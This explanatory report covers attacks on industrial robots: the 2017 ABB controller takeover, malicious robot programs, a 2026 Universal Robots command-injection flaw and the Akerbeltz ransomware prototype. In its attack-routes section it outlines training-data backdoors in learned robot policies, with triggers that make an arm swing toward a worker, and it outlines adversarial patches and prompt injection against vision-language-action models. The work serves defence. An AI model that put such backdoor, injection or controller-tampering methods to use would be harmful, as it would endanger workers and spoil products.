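# Security of learning industrial robots: preventing hacking and misdirection

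## What a learning industrial robot is and how it can be misdirected

An industrial robot is a computer-controlled mechanical arm that its owner can reprogram for different jobs. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) follows the International Organization for Standardization in defining it as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed or recorded beforehand. A learning industrial robot gets its movements from a trained model, called a learned policy, that turns camera images directly into movements. If the model also takes a written or spoken instruction, such as "grey screws to the left", it is a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

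Either sort of robot can be misdirected, meaning that someone other than its operator makes it do work the operator did not intend. An attacker can do this by breaking into the computer that drives the arm, or without breaking into anything, for example by putting a printed pattern on the workbench that makes a model mistake a black screw for a grey one.

### The parts of a robot cell

A robot cell is an arm and whatever it needs around it to do one job. In a small cell, an arm might pick screws off a table and sort them, grey into the left container and black into the right. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave this task to two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*. A worker might also stand beside the table, tipping out the mixed screws and carrying off the full containers.

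The arm is a chain of motor-driven joints that ends in a tool, here a gripper. It is controlled by the robot controller, a computer that turns a program or a model's output into motor commands. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues compared the product lines of ABB, COMAU, Yaskawa, FANUC and KUKA and found the same basic layout in all of them. Work passes down through four levels. The task level specifies a job, such as sorting screws. The action level turns the job into paths through space, and the primitive level turns the paths into exact trajectories. The servo level compares each joint's measured position with its intended position and corrects the signal to the motor. In the ABB controller they examined, a main computer did everything down to the trajectory and a second computer ran the motors.

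The operator controls the robot with a teach pendant, a hand-held panel like a heavy tablet with a joystick and physical buttons. In manual mode, the operator steers the arm from the pendant. On the ABB robot, the arm moved only while the operator held down a switch on the pendant. In automatic mode, the controller runs a stored program with nobody at the pendant.

A safety controller watches for dangerous conditions, such as a pressed emergency stop, and halts the arm. ABB's version was a board of fixed circuits and relays that the user could not reprogram. But Quarta and colleagues noticed that manufacturers were moving safety functions into software, especially on collaborative arms, which work next to people without a fence. On one such arm, the switch between manual and automatic mode was a software panel on the pendant. This matters for security because an attacker on the network can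 alter software but not relay wiring.

Outside the cabinet there is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that switches and coordinates the machines of a production line. In the screw cell it might run the conveyor that brings the next batch and signal the arm to start. The plant network connects all this equipment. Ideally the robots have their own isolated network, but Quarta and colleagues found that outsiders could often still reach it, either from the internet or through the robot maker's remote maintenance link. In one large car plant they describe, all 259 robots were connected to central control and monitoring systems.

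A learned policy adds cameras and one more computer. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt, Meister and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell of this kind that Siemens engineers built at a company factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two Universal Robots arms had cameras on their wrists, and another camera was mounted on the frame of the cell. The model ran on an industrial PC with a powerful graphics processor, which computed the next short run of movements while the arms were still carrying out the last one. In effect, the added computer takes over the upper levels of the old hierarchy, while the robot controller still drives the motors.

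Learning industrial robots come with their own cameras, sensors, wireless links and update channels, each a possible way in for an attacker, as the trade news site PYMNTS points out. The network still needs defending as well, because the controller, the pendant port and the maintenance link remain. PYMNTS therefore goes too far in concluding that the machine has replaced the network as the thing to defend.

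### Programmed and learned control

An ordinary robot program is text. Engineers write it in the manufacturer's own language (ABB's is called RAPID), often on a simulated copy of the robot, or they use a hand control to move the arm to each position and store the coordinates. A screw-sorting program, for example, will contain a line that sends grey screws to the left container. Anyone who suspects tampering can compare the controller's copy with the approved copy line by line and see whether "left" has been changed to "right". Plants may not make this comparison, however. Quarta and colleagues surveyed robot users and found that in many cases nobody was accountable for changes to program code.

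A learned policy has no line of code for a rule such as "grey goes left". It is a file of numbers, none of which holds that rule on its own. Training adjusts the numbers until the model's output resembles a set of demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the arm through the task. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies from seven countries, warns plant owners that it may be hard to understand how a model reaches its output, and therefore hard to diagnose errors or audit the system properly.

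An owner can check whether anyone has swapped the model since delivery by comparing the file on the cell's computer with the supplier's copy, bit for bit. But a match doesn't show that the model behaves correctly. If someone tampered with the demonstrations before training, the supplier's copy already contains the wrong behaviour, and the two files still match.

The remaining safeguards are to check the data and test the robot. Zhu and colleagues did both, but to ensure quality rather than to stop attackers. They recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours in total, reviewed each one by hand and discarded the faulty ones, which made up less than 5%. They also required a success rate of at least 70% before starting the next round of data collection. People can watch ten hours of recordings, but the team started from Pi0.5, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence had already trained,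 and reviewing the factory's own recordings reveals nothing about the data used for that earlier training. Testing is also incomplete, because it covers only the scenes that somebody thought to set up.

The robot controller still enforces its limits on position, speed and force, whatever the source of the command, but these limits cannot prevent some errors. As Zhang and colleagues observe, an arm that smoothly puts an object into the wrong container stays within all of them.

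### Robots in use, and how many of them learn

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before and more than double the number seven years earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Companies installed over 600,000 new robots in 2025, up 11%, and 354,000 of those (59%) went to China. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029.

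These headline figures do not separate arms that run learned policies from the rest, so the evidence on how common such arms are is indirect. In its position paper on artificial intelligence, IFR describes trained vision models as common on production lines, where they recognise objects and find defects. It describes reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns movements by trial and error, as "still emerging in industrial settings". IFR's *AI In Robotics* (2026), which announced the paper, forecasts that AI will spread widely through robot applications over the next five to ten years. As a trade body, IFR has no reason to be pessimistic about adoption, so its use of the word "emerging" is stronger evidence than its forecast.

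Survey figures suggest the same, with some caveats. According to the Manufacturing Leadership Council, 9% of manufacturers already use "physical AI" and 22% plan to within two years. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company that sells such robots, reported these figures in a press release. "Physical AI" is also a loose term, and a company with a single trial robot would presumably count. Humanoid robots get most of the publicity but are a small part of the market. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, a Romanian report on IFR's statistics, puts their 2025 sales for industrial and professional use at about 7,000. Customers bought many of those to generate training data, and carmakers that try them out typically have fewer than ten.

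The Erlangen trial illustrates why adoption is slow. The robot had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a half-packed cardboard box with nothing sticking up, so that the lid would close. After about 900 practice demonstrations in a mock cell and roughly two weeks on the factory floor, the team reported that success rates "did not meet expectations". In 65% of the failed attempts, part of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the arm picked up several bags at once. Embodied AI claims 98% reliability on a cable-handling job for an electronics manufacturer, but this is the vendor's own account and does not name the customer. In 2026, learned policies are doing paid factory work in a few places and are on trial in somewhat more.

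### Security, safety and integrity

CISA and its partners keep two words apart that everyday speech mixes up. Safety means physical safety: the machine does not injure people or wreck property. Security means protecting information and information systems, and in particular three properties of them. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something. Availability means that the system works when its owner needs it. Integrity means that programs, settings, data and commands are what their owner set and that nobody has altered them. (Quarta and colleagues use "integrity" more narrowly, for a controller that keeps badly written control logic from damaging the robot. The broader sense is the usual one in security work.)

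A robot can be safe but insecure. If someone swaps the two containers in the screw cell's program, the arm still moves slowly and stops when the worker presses the button, but it keeps doing the wrong job.

Robot controllers and PLCs are operational technology (OT), which the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. *NIST 800.82*, a page by the European manufacturing research association EFFRA on an earlier edition of the guide, gives the typical priorities for control systems as availability and integrity, followed by confidentiality. Offices tend to put confidentiality first. The order differs because changing a robot program can alter how a heavy machine moves next to a person, whereas copying it harms the company but leaves the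 arm working as before.

Stoppages are also very expensive. Quarta and colleagues quote a FANUC vice president who put the lost profit from unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 a minute. Because a security update may require stopping the line and may introduce new faults, owners put it off. Putting availability first therefore puts integrity at risk, since known weaknesses stay open for much longer than they would on an office computer.

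### Four ways to misdirect a robot

The attack routes differ most in the access an attacker needs. Some require a connection to the plant's machines, while one requires only a chance to leave an object on the table.

An attacker needs a path to the robot's controller, which may start from another computer on the factory network, the maker's remote-maintenance link, or the open internet. Quarta and colleagues searched two public indexes of internet-connected devices for about two weeks and counted 28 robots with an exposed file-transfer service. That figure is now old, and they searched for only a handful of brands. A contractor who can plug a cable into the cabinet's service port has all the access of a network attacker and more. Once in control of the controller, as the researchers were with their ABB robot, an attacker can make the arm do nearly anything it is mechanically capable of and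 can falsify what the pendant displays. Dividing the plant's network into zones makes the remote path longer but doesn't stop a contractor with physical access.

Attacking through the program is easier, because the attacker only needs to be able to change the file, with or without permission. The file is on the controller and often on the programmer's PC as well, and an operator can edit it from the pendant, so an employee with a grudge may not need to break in. Quarta and colleagues warn that if the controller does not verify that the program it loads is the one the programmer wrote, an attacker with access to the file can introduce small defects into the products. A robot that runs a learned policy is still open to this attack, because ordinary software has to load the model, set the top speed and define the area in which the arm may move, and that software is as easy to edit as before.

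An attack through training data or a supplied model needs no access to the factory. The attacker needs access to the source of the data or model, possibly months before anyone installs the robot. Zhang and colleagues note that developers gather demonstrations on a large scale from people who steer robots remotely, sometimes from crowds of contributors, and that data and pretrained models may come from third parties whom the buyer cannot always trust. The attacker may aim to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Some backdoors therefore require access again later, when someone has to bring the trigger into view.

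The last route is through the robot's camera images or instructions, and it can work even when the model is sound and the network is intact. The attacker only needs to place something in front of a camera or get words into the text that a VLA takes as its instruction. A visitor could do the first, and so could a supplier whose labeled cartons arrive at the table. The object may be an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a vision model err. The words may amount to what CISA and its partners call prompt injection, in which a model follows text from someone with no right to give it orders. A policy that takes only images has no instruction channel to abuse. Misleading patterns can also affect a programmed robot with a camera, but only at the points where its program uses the camera, whereas every movement of a learned policy depends on the image.

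Quarta and colleagues sort attackers' goals into four groups: altering what the factory produces, physically harming machines or people, halting the plant, and accessing confidential data. The table applies much the same division to the screw cell. Its entries are possibilities inferred from the kind of access each route gives, not actual incidents.

| Way in | Harm to people | Spoiled products | Stopped production | Stolen designs |
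|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and controller | Arm moves at full speed while the pendant shows manual mode | Arm releases screws slightly off target | Attacker holds the arm in its stop state | Attacker copies programs and production volumes |
| Program | New path crosses the worker's side of the table | Containers swapped, or one black screw in every few hundred goes left | Program halts in each cycle | Anyone who can open the file can copy it |
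| Training data or supplied model | Arm swings towards the worker when the trigger is in view | Arm drops black screws when the trigger is in view | Arm idles when the trigger is in view | Attacker copies the demonstrations, which show how the plant does the job |
| Camera view or instruction | Arm reaches for the worker's hand as if it were a screw | Model takes black screws for grey | Model finds no screws and the arm stands still | Little or nothing |

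The safety controller helps most with the "harm to people" column. A cap on speed or force applies whether a command comes from a program or a misled model, so long as the attacker cannot change the cap. An attacker who has taken over the controller may be able to change it if it is only a software setting, but one who has only put a sticker on the worktable to mislead the model cannot.

That protection does little to prevent spoiled products, because sorting a screw wrongly takes as gentle a movement as sorting it correctly. The harm is not always smaller, either. If the grey and black screws differ in strength and the containers supply a car assembly line, a few hundred wrongly sorted screws could end up in vehicles. Quarta and colleagues make the same point about welding, where a minimal change can weaken a car body and put whoever later drives the car at risk.

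## The 2017 attack on an ABB robot controller

In 2017, researchers at Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro took over an ABB factory robot through its network connection. They made it trace a slightly crooked line while its program still specified a straight one. Quarta and colleagues presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. *Rogue Robots*, by Maggi, Quarta and colleagues, is a less technical account written for Trend Micro.

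The robot was an IRB140, a six-jointed arm that can lift 6 kg and has to work inside a cage. Its controller was an IRC5, which ABB had sold widely. The installation cost about $75,000. An attacker could prepare an attack for less, since second-hand IRB140 arms with an older controller started at $13,000, and ABB offered its controller software and a simulator as free downloads. The researchers learned most of what they needed from public documents.

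The researchers assumed an attacker who can reach the controller over a network but has no valid password or inside knowledge. They did not study how the attacker gets onto the factory network, so their results cover what an intruder can do once there but not how often intrusions happen.

The flaws were common ones. The controller had built-in passwords that its owner could not change, and it briefly did not check passwords during startup. Some of its services mishandled over-long input, which can let an outsider run code. Nothing verified that the pendant's software came from ABB. The researchers combined flaws like these to gain complete and lasting control. The computers inside the cabinet trusted one another, so taking over the main one was enough to control the rest.

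Quarta and colleagues judged the consequences against three requirements that any industrial robot should meet. Accuracy means the robot reads its sensors precisely and moves within an acceptable error. Safety means it gives operators correct information, lets them trigger an emergency stop, and then stops quickly. Integrity, in their narrow sense, means bad control logic cannot make the robot damage itself. They count a violation of any of these requirements as an attack if it starts through a digital route.

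### Five kinds of attack

The researchers sort attacks by what the intruder changes. They did not take all five equally far.

| What the attacker changes | What the robot then does | How far the researchers went |
|---|---|---|
| Control parameters | Strays from its path, overshoots or presses too hard | Halved one setting and measured the path |
| Calibration | Moves a joint to the wrong place, or moves unexpectedly on starting | Prepared the altered files but did not start the arm |
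| Program | Carries out an altered job | Gained the access needed to load their own programs |
| State shown to the operator | Stays ready to move while the pendant shows the motors off | Altered the pendant's display |
| Actual state | Changes to automatic mode, or ignores an emergency stop, without the operator's knowledge | Found signs in the software of another ABB arm that its mode could be changed this way |

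The conclusion of *Rogue Robots* lists all five attacks as demonstrated in the laboratory, but the academic paper supports a smaller claim. The team had no access to ABB's two-armed YuMi robot and inferred the attack on its mode switch from reading its code.

*Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory* (Pogliani, Quarta and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same group, explains that a robot's program doesn't contain everything that determines its movement. The controller also needs parameters such as the weight of the arm, which it uses to work out how hard to drive the motors. If an attacker changes the weight in a configuration file, the robot misses its target even though its program is unaltered. Comparing the program with the approved copy would not detect this, though it would expose the more obvious attack of changing the program itself.

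### Why a changed setting bends the path

The servo level of the controller runs a feedback loop for each joint. The loop turns the error, *e*, which is the gap between the joint's intended and measured angles, into a drive signal for the motor:

drive signal = *Kp* × *e* + *Ki* × (sum of *e* over time) + *Kd* × (rate of change of *e*)

The three multipliers, called gains, are stored in a file. *Kp*, the proportional gain, determines how strongly the motor responds to an error of a given size. The researchers halved *Kp* for the first joint, which turns the arm on its base, and programmed a straight horizontal movement.

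A simplified loop shows what this does. Suppose the joint's speed is just *Kp* times the error, and ignore the other two terms. To turn at 4 degrees a second with a *Kp* of 20 per second, the joint has to trail its target by 0.2 degrees, because a smaller error would not produce enough speed. With a *Kp* of 10 it trails by 0.4 degrees. At a tool 45 cm from the axis, the extra 0.2 degrees comes to about 1.6 mm. (The other two terms reduce the lag in a real controller, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not model the ABB arm.)

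An arm draws a straight line by turning several joints in step, so if one lags more than it should, the tool leaves the line. On a path of roughly 30 cm, the IRB140's tool strayed from its normal course by less than 2 mm. When the arm drew the line with a stylus on a tablet, the drawings made with and without the attack looked the same at normal size. According to Maggi and colleagues, an operator standing beside the robot would not have noticed a difference.

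The attack was also unlikely to set off an alarm, because the motors were working and the joint was following its target with only a slight delay. A controller that supervises position and speed can stop the arm when the error grows too large, but it has to tolerate the lag that occurs in normal work, and a small extra lag can fit within that margin. ABB had encrypted the settings file, but the researchers could reconstruct the keys from the controller's software, and the controller accepted their altered version.

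The researchers used the controller's own position data to measure the deviation that the halved gain caused, so a plant could have detected it by comparing those data with a record of normal operation. Altered calibration can make an error undetectable even by this comparison. The calibration data correct known measurement errors in a joint's sensor. If the stored correction is wrong by 0.2 degrees, the control loop drives the joint until the calculated error is zero and leaves it 0.2 degrees from where it should be. The controller's records then show a perfect movement, so someone would have to measure the arm from outside to find the shift. The same would be true if an attacker falsified the position readings themselves.

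Quarta and colleagues also expected a cruder effect, in which a joint would move erratically if someone changed its calibration while the arm stood still and then started it. If the change came during a movement, a controller that supervises position could detect the jump and stop, and an attacker who kept repeating the change could hold the robot in its stop state. The team prepared files meant to drive the joints past their mechanical limits, but did not run them because the test could have destroyed the arm. A technician who normally operated the robot read the files and confirmed that the effects would be destructive, and the researchers checked the relevant parts of the controller's code. The destructive effect is therefore a well-informed prediction, unlike the 2 mm, which was measured.

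### What 2 mm does to a product

A shift of 2 mm can matter a great deal in welding, though it hardly matters when an arm drops screws into a container. A weld seam 4 mm wide, centred on the line where two plates meet, extends 2 mm onto each plate. If the seam shifts by almost 2 mm, nearly all of it lies on one plate and the other is barely attached, although the seam itself may look normal.

Because the lag grows with speed, the jobs most at risk are those where the tool works while it moves, such as welding, gluing and milling. An arm that pauses before it grips has time to catch up.

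Inspection would stop many of these parts. Maggi and colleagues acknowledge that defective parts would have to pass every check on the line to reach a customer, and that a factory might instead have to scrap large batches. They also raise the possibility of extortion, which they call hypothetical. An attacker would spoil some of the goods, list which ones, and ask for money in exchange for the list. They note that criminals may prefer quicker ways to get paid.

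### The false display and ABB's reply

For the safety attack, the researchers altered the pendant's software so that the screen showed manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. An operator who trusted the screen could walk up to the arm just before an attacker moved it.

ABB objected, and on 18 May 2017 Trend Micro added the objection to *Rogue Robots*. ABB wrote that the display is only for information and is not part of the safety system. Regulations require guarding around the robot's working area, and anyone who enters that area while the robot is in automatic mode triggers a protective stop, whatever the screen shows. This is a good answer for a cell built to the rules, because the arm would stop even though the attack would still deceive the operator.

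The researchers replied that, according to their survey of robot users, some installations do not follow the rules. The published answers support this only weakly. Eleven of 18 respondents had customised their safety measures, and five of 17 found the standard ones too limiting, but customising a safety measure does not necessarily break a rule. In the paper's appendix, the researchers treat the customising as a sign of greater care, since it included sensors that track people.

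The survey was small. The team wrote to 50 experts and 20 replied, including 11 who worked only in academia. Five of 18 said their robot controllers were accessible from the internet, and five of 18 enforced no access rules on the robot. Fifteen of 17 had never had the robots' network audited. Nine of 17 did not consider a cyberattack on robots realistic. Quarta and colleagues report several of these answers as percentages, so the "30%" with robots on the internet means five people. They say they would need more participants for statistically significant results.

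### Counting exposed devices

The internet searches produced much larger numbers, but mostly for things other than robots. The team found 28 robots with an exposed file-transfer service: nine from FANUC, nine from Yaskawa, five from ABB, four from Kawasaki and one from Mitsubishi. Even this count may be too high, because the paper lists five search results for ABB but only three distinct ABB controllers. One of those three allowed access without an account. For ethical reasons, the team did not connect to any of the robots and relied on data the search services had already collected.

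By late March 2017, Maggi and colleagues had found 83,673 industrial routers, which connect machines to remote maintenance services. The routers came from 12 manufacturers, and 5,105 of them required no login. Sierra Wireless accounted for 50,341. eWON, the brand that ABB resold as its own remote service box, accounted for 6,219, of which 1,160 required no login.

These numbers are not a count of reachable robots, because a router may serve any industrial machine and the team did not look behind the routers. A router that shows a login page to the internet may also be working as its owner intended. The count is also incomplete, because it covers only devices that identified themselves in a recognisable way, and a robot behind a router does not show up as a robot. The most worrying findings are the 5,105 routers without a login and the severe flaw the researchers found in ABB's service box,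 which let an outsider read the box's configuration without a password. Together they make it plausible that an attacker could reach a robot through its remote-maintenance connection, though nobody in this study did so in a working factory.

### Repairs and what stands in their way

ABB confirmed the flaws, fixed or mitigated them, and issued an advisory before the paper came out. eWON repaired its router. Some problems remained because a few of the flaws were hard to remove without breaking the controller's startup process. ABB disagreed that it was a flaw for the file of user passwords to be only trivially obfuscated. It considered this to be by design, since its user accounts existed more to prevent mistakes than to keep attackers out.

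A factory robot stays in service much longer than an office computer, and its maker has to support many old models at once. As a result, some known flaws, called "forever-day" vulnerabilities, never get patched. The ABB controller's software was also easy to attack because it ran all code with the highest privileges, so a flaw anywhere could give an attacker full control. The next version of its operating system had offered a way to separate programs since 2004, but ABB's newer controller software still did not use it twelve years later. Separating programs adds overhead, which is a problem because a robot's control software has to meet strict deadlines.

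Quarta and colleagues recommend digital signatures, so that the controller runs only firmware signed by the maker and programs signed by the customer. This is difficult in practice because keys must be issued and managed for every customer, and operators routinely edit programs at the pendant. The researchers suggest a compromise in which the controller requires a signature only when the robot goes into automatic mode. To deal with false displays, they propose a switch, wired directly to the controller, that the operator uses to confirm any dangerous change of state. As a stopgap, they favour detecting abnormal behaviour over blocking it, because blocking can itself stop production.

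The security company Alias Robotics later tested the same arm with the compact version of the controller for its customers and found about 25 flaws, many of which it rated critical. It praises ABB's prompt response, although the two companies disagreed about several of the remedies. One of ABB's suppliers had no patches for its part of the system and planned none because it had discontinued the product. Alias Robotics also found several production systems still using default passwords from publicly available manuals. The company sells security assessments, so it has an interest in finding problems, but its account is consistent with the barriers that the 2017 team described.

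### Programs that carry the attack

Many robot programming languages can read and write files, open network connections, and load further code while a program is running. Engineers need these functions to connect a robot to cameras and other machines, but Pogliani and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can also use them to get around the controller's other defences. On ABB's controller, a program ran with full rights no matter who had written it. A user with permission only to edit and run programs could therefore write one that read or changed files that the user's own account could not access.

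The same team found a flawed program in ABB's online app store. The program, a small web server for sharing files from the robot, let anyone who could connect to it read any file on the controller. Users had downloaded it a few hundred times before ABB removed it.

*Detecting Insecure Code Patterns in Industrial Robot Programs* (Pogliani, Maggi and colleagues, 2020) compared the programming languages of eight robot manufacturers. ABB's and FANUC's languages had every sensitive function on the researchers' list, while Kawasaki's and Universal Robots' had only those for communicating with other systems. The researchers do not blame the manufacturers for offering these functions, since programmers can use them securely.

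A program written without malicious intent can still be dangerous if it doesn't check its input. Some programs move the arm to coordinates they receive over the network, and none of those the researchers examined authenticated the sender or checked whether the coordinates were sensible. Several were adapters from ROS-Industrial, an open-source project that links factory arms to the Robot Operating System, which is widely used in research. This matters particularly for learning robots, because a learned policy that runs on its own computer needs a link of this kind to send movements to the arm. If the link is unprotected, an attacker can send movements directly, without having to fool the model.

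A program can also be malicious from the start. The researchers describe a hypothetical case in which someone compromises the company that writes a plant's robot programs and adds a routine that fetches the harmful code after installation, so the program looks almost normal on delivery. They wrote working malware of this kind to show that robot languages were powerful enough for it.

They also built an automatic checker for programs written in ABB's and KUKA's languages. It marks each value that enters a program from outside, for example from the network, and follows the value through every assignment and function call. If a marked value reaches a sensitive instruction, such as one that moves the robot or opens a file, without first passing a check, the tool reports the lines involved. This technique, known as taint analysis, was already common for web software.

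The checker rediscovered the flaw in ABB's app store program without guidance and flagged the team's own malware. In a ten-file program for moving a robot by external commands, it raised 51 warnings, nine of them false. None of the programs the team analysed checked its input properly. *Target of attack*, a trade news report from B2B Cyber Security, puts the total at 40 cases of vulnerable code. The sample size is less clear. The summary of *OTRazor* (2020), a talk by a member of the team, gives 50 programs, and the summary of another talk, *Guarding the Factory Floor* (2020), gives 100 program files. These may be two ways of counting the same collection.

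These results don't give a rate for factories because the team collected code from public sites, kept only programs that used the sensitive functions, and included demonstrations and experimental code. The checker looks only for risky handling of outside data. It would not report an edit that makes a screw-sorting program swap its two containers, because that change involves no outside data.

### What one controller proves about others

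Quarta and colleagues argue that the arm they tested is representative of a large class of robots, because the big manufacturers use similar controller designs. This is convincing for the five kinds of attack, since every such robot has control settings, calibration data, a program, a mode of operation and some display of its state. It is less convincing for the particular flaws, as the researchers acknowledge, because controllers with the same layout may run quite different software.

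The best later evidence comes from the 2019 study, in which the group examined the software of Universal Robots, a maker of collaborative arms. They found weaknesses of the same sort as ABB's. Services accepted program commands over the network without a login, all the software ran with the highest privileges, and built-in passwords were the same on every unit. The company did not change the network service, because it worked as designed. It advised customers to use a firewall and to keep the robot off any network unless the job required one. A separate flaw in the same maker's arms followed in 2026. The group ran the software on an ordinary computer with no arm attached, so the study did not measure how an attack bends an arm's path.

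The group found that one of its own machines, a KUKA controller from 2011, was already infected with malware. The controller had antivirus software and was not connected to a network, but the malware had come in on a USB stick or similar device. It was a common type that steals passwords for online games and did not target robots. One case cannot show how common such infections are, but it shows that a controller can be infected without a network connection or a determined attacker.

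Weak passwords and misplaced trust in the network are therefore not limited to ABB. The deviation of up to 2 mm comes from one arm running software that is now many years old, and a different controller might follow the path more closely or stop sooner. None of these studies attacked a FANUC or Yaskawa controller, although those two brands had the most exposed robots in the 2017 count.

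## The 2026 flaw in Universal Robots' collaborative arms

In May 2026, Universal Robots disclosed that someone with network access to one of its arms might be able to run commands on the arm's control computer without logging in. The Danish company made the two arms used in the Erlangen trial. Vera Mens, a researcher at Claroty, which sells security for industrial equipment, found and reported the flaw. It is listed as CVE-2026-8153 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of security flaws.

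The flaw is in PolyScope 5, the software that operators use to program and run the arm. Its Dashboard Server takes simple orders from other computers, such as starting or stopping a program. According to Universal Robots' advisory *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), the server passed text from the network to the operating system without neutralising characters that have a special meaning there. An attacker could therefore include a command in a message, and the operating system would run it. This is called command injection. Every version of PolyScope 5 before 5.25.1 has the flaw.

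### What the attack needs and what it gives

An attack works only if the Dashboard Server is on and the attacker's computer can reach its port, the numbered channel on which the server listens. Universal Robots says that it does not design its arms for direct internet access and that a company firewall normally blocks it. The arms ship with their ports closed.

However, the on-off setting was not always reliable. Universal Robots told customers in its *Safety Notice* (24 March 2026) that on versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, some network services kept running although the screen showed them as disabled. Closed ports still kept outsiders away from these services, but an owner who had once opened a port by hand could wrongly believe it was shut. The company did not name the services, but if the Dashboard Server was one of them, switching it off on those versions would not have protected an arm with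 an open port.

Universal Robots also warned in the notice that some services that control the arm kept accepting remote commands while an operator was steering it from the pendant, so the arm could move unexpectedly with a person in reach. The company knew of no such case and considered one unlikely, but said it could result in serious injury or death.

In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Mens says the least severe outcome of an intrusion is complete control of one arm. The control box is an ordinary Linux computer connected to other equipment, so an attacker could move from it to more arms and the machines around them. This is her assessment, and she did not describe a test on a moving arm.

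### What the score of 9.8 measures

CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) gives the flaw 9.8 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. For a flaw like this one, the system adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for how much damage it does, and rounds up:

ease = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

damage = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 5.87

The four factors after 8.22 stand for an attack that works across a network and needs no unusual circumstances, login or user mistake. Each 0.44 stands for a total loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. These are the worst values on the scale, and together they give 9.76. If the attacker had needed an ordinary user's login, one 0.85 would have been 0.62 and the score would have been 8.8.

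The score does not reflect how many arms an attacker can reach, how likely an attack is, or whether anyone works beside the arm. An arm behind a strict firewall with the Dashboard Server off gets the same 9.8 as one that the whole plant can reach. Under the newer version 4.0 of the scoring system, the flaw scores 9.3. That score is based on no harm to other systems, so it leaves out Mens's concern that an attack could spread to a whole fleet.

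### Repair and reports of attacks

Universal Robots released the repaired version on 19 March 2026, fifty days before the flaw became public. The only hint of the repair in *Release note Software version 5.25.x* (2026) was the entry "Security fixes" in a list of changes to the user interface. A quiet release gives owners a head start on attackers only if the owners have a reason to install it. Many owners had one, because a safety notice five days later told them to move to the same version. Owners of versions older than 5.17.0 had no such prompt, although their arms had the flaw too.

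The public record of the flaw appeared on Friday 8 May. Its history in Arawa's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) shows that it first listed the fixed version as 5.21.1 and was corrected to 5.25.1 on Monday 11 May. Anyone running version 5.22 who checked the record that weekend would have wrongly concluded that the arm was safe.

Universal Robots recommends that owners who cannot update at once isolate the arm behind a firewall, switch off the Dashboard Server if nothing uses it, and allow connections only from specified computers.

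When CISA published its advisory on 14 May, it had received no reports of attacks. In the record that GCVE (2026) reproduces, the agency also judged that an attacker could automate the attack. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026) describes the flaw as "confirmed to be exploited in the wild", which contradicts CISA and the manufacturer. Later in the year, the tracking service OffSeq (2026) still had no reports of attacks or public attack code, and its own sensors had detected no attack traffic. The lack of traffic is weak evidence, because sensors on the internet would probably miss an attack inside a factory. But without a named victim or a described incident, the claim that attacks have happened is too weak to accept.

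### The ransomware prototype

Researchers had been arguing with Universal Robots about its network services for years. In 2018, CISA's *Universal Robots Robot Controllers* also gave a score of 9.8 to an older arm's program service, which required no login. Pogliani and colleagues described the same weakness.

The sharpest dispute was with the Spanish company Alias Robotics. In *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019), Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues described Akerbeltz, a ransomware prototype they had built there to press Universal Robots for repairs. Ransomware locks a computer or encrypts its files until the owner pays. Akerbeltz took over a UR3, a small arm from Universal Robots' older CB series.

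The program covered the pendant's screen with a message and disabled most of the arm's functions. It encrypted the programs stored in the control box, changed the password, and closed network ports that the owner might have used to regain control. It also disabled the default safety configuration. The researchers could deliver it over the network or by USB stick, and they used a USB stick in their recorded demonstration. They withheld the code and the details of how it worked.

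The prototype showed that one intruder with full rights could make this arm useless and reach its safety settings, including the speed and force caps that limit a misled model. The researchers argued that a more aggressive attacker could make the arm injure someone or damage itself, but they did not try this. The owner would have to do more than remove such malware, because the company's manual requires anyone who changes a safety parameter to treat the robot as new and repeat its safety approval.

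Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they emailed several reports to Universal Robots and received no formal answer. In December 2019 they presented the prototype at a robotics conference in Stuttgart, where company representatives told them the robot "is designed to be open". Alias Robotics (2020) gave the company 90 days. When that period ended on 31 March 2020, Alias Robotics began publishing flaws in what it called the week of Universal Robots bugs, and by the end of the week it had counted 86 flaws.

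Alias Robotics sells robot security and promoted its own protective product for these arms in both the paper and the public argument. Its counts of flaws therefore deserve caution, including its claim in the paper to have found more than 300 new ones, which it rated with a scoring method that members of the same team had helped devise. The central complaint has better support. NVD's *CVE-2020-10265* (2020), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database that came from Alias Robotics, describes a Dashboard Server with no authentication, through which anyone on the network could stop programs or reset safety. Universal Robots did not dispute this in its official reply of April 2022. It pointed to software version 5.10, which had added a configurable firewall and made it easier to send commands through an encrypted tunnel. It wrote that the older CB2 and CB3 arms depend on a protected network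 and trusted devices.

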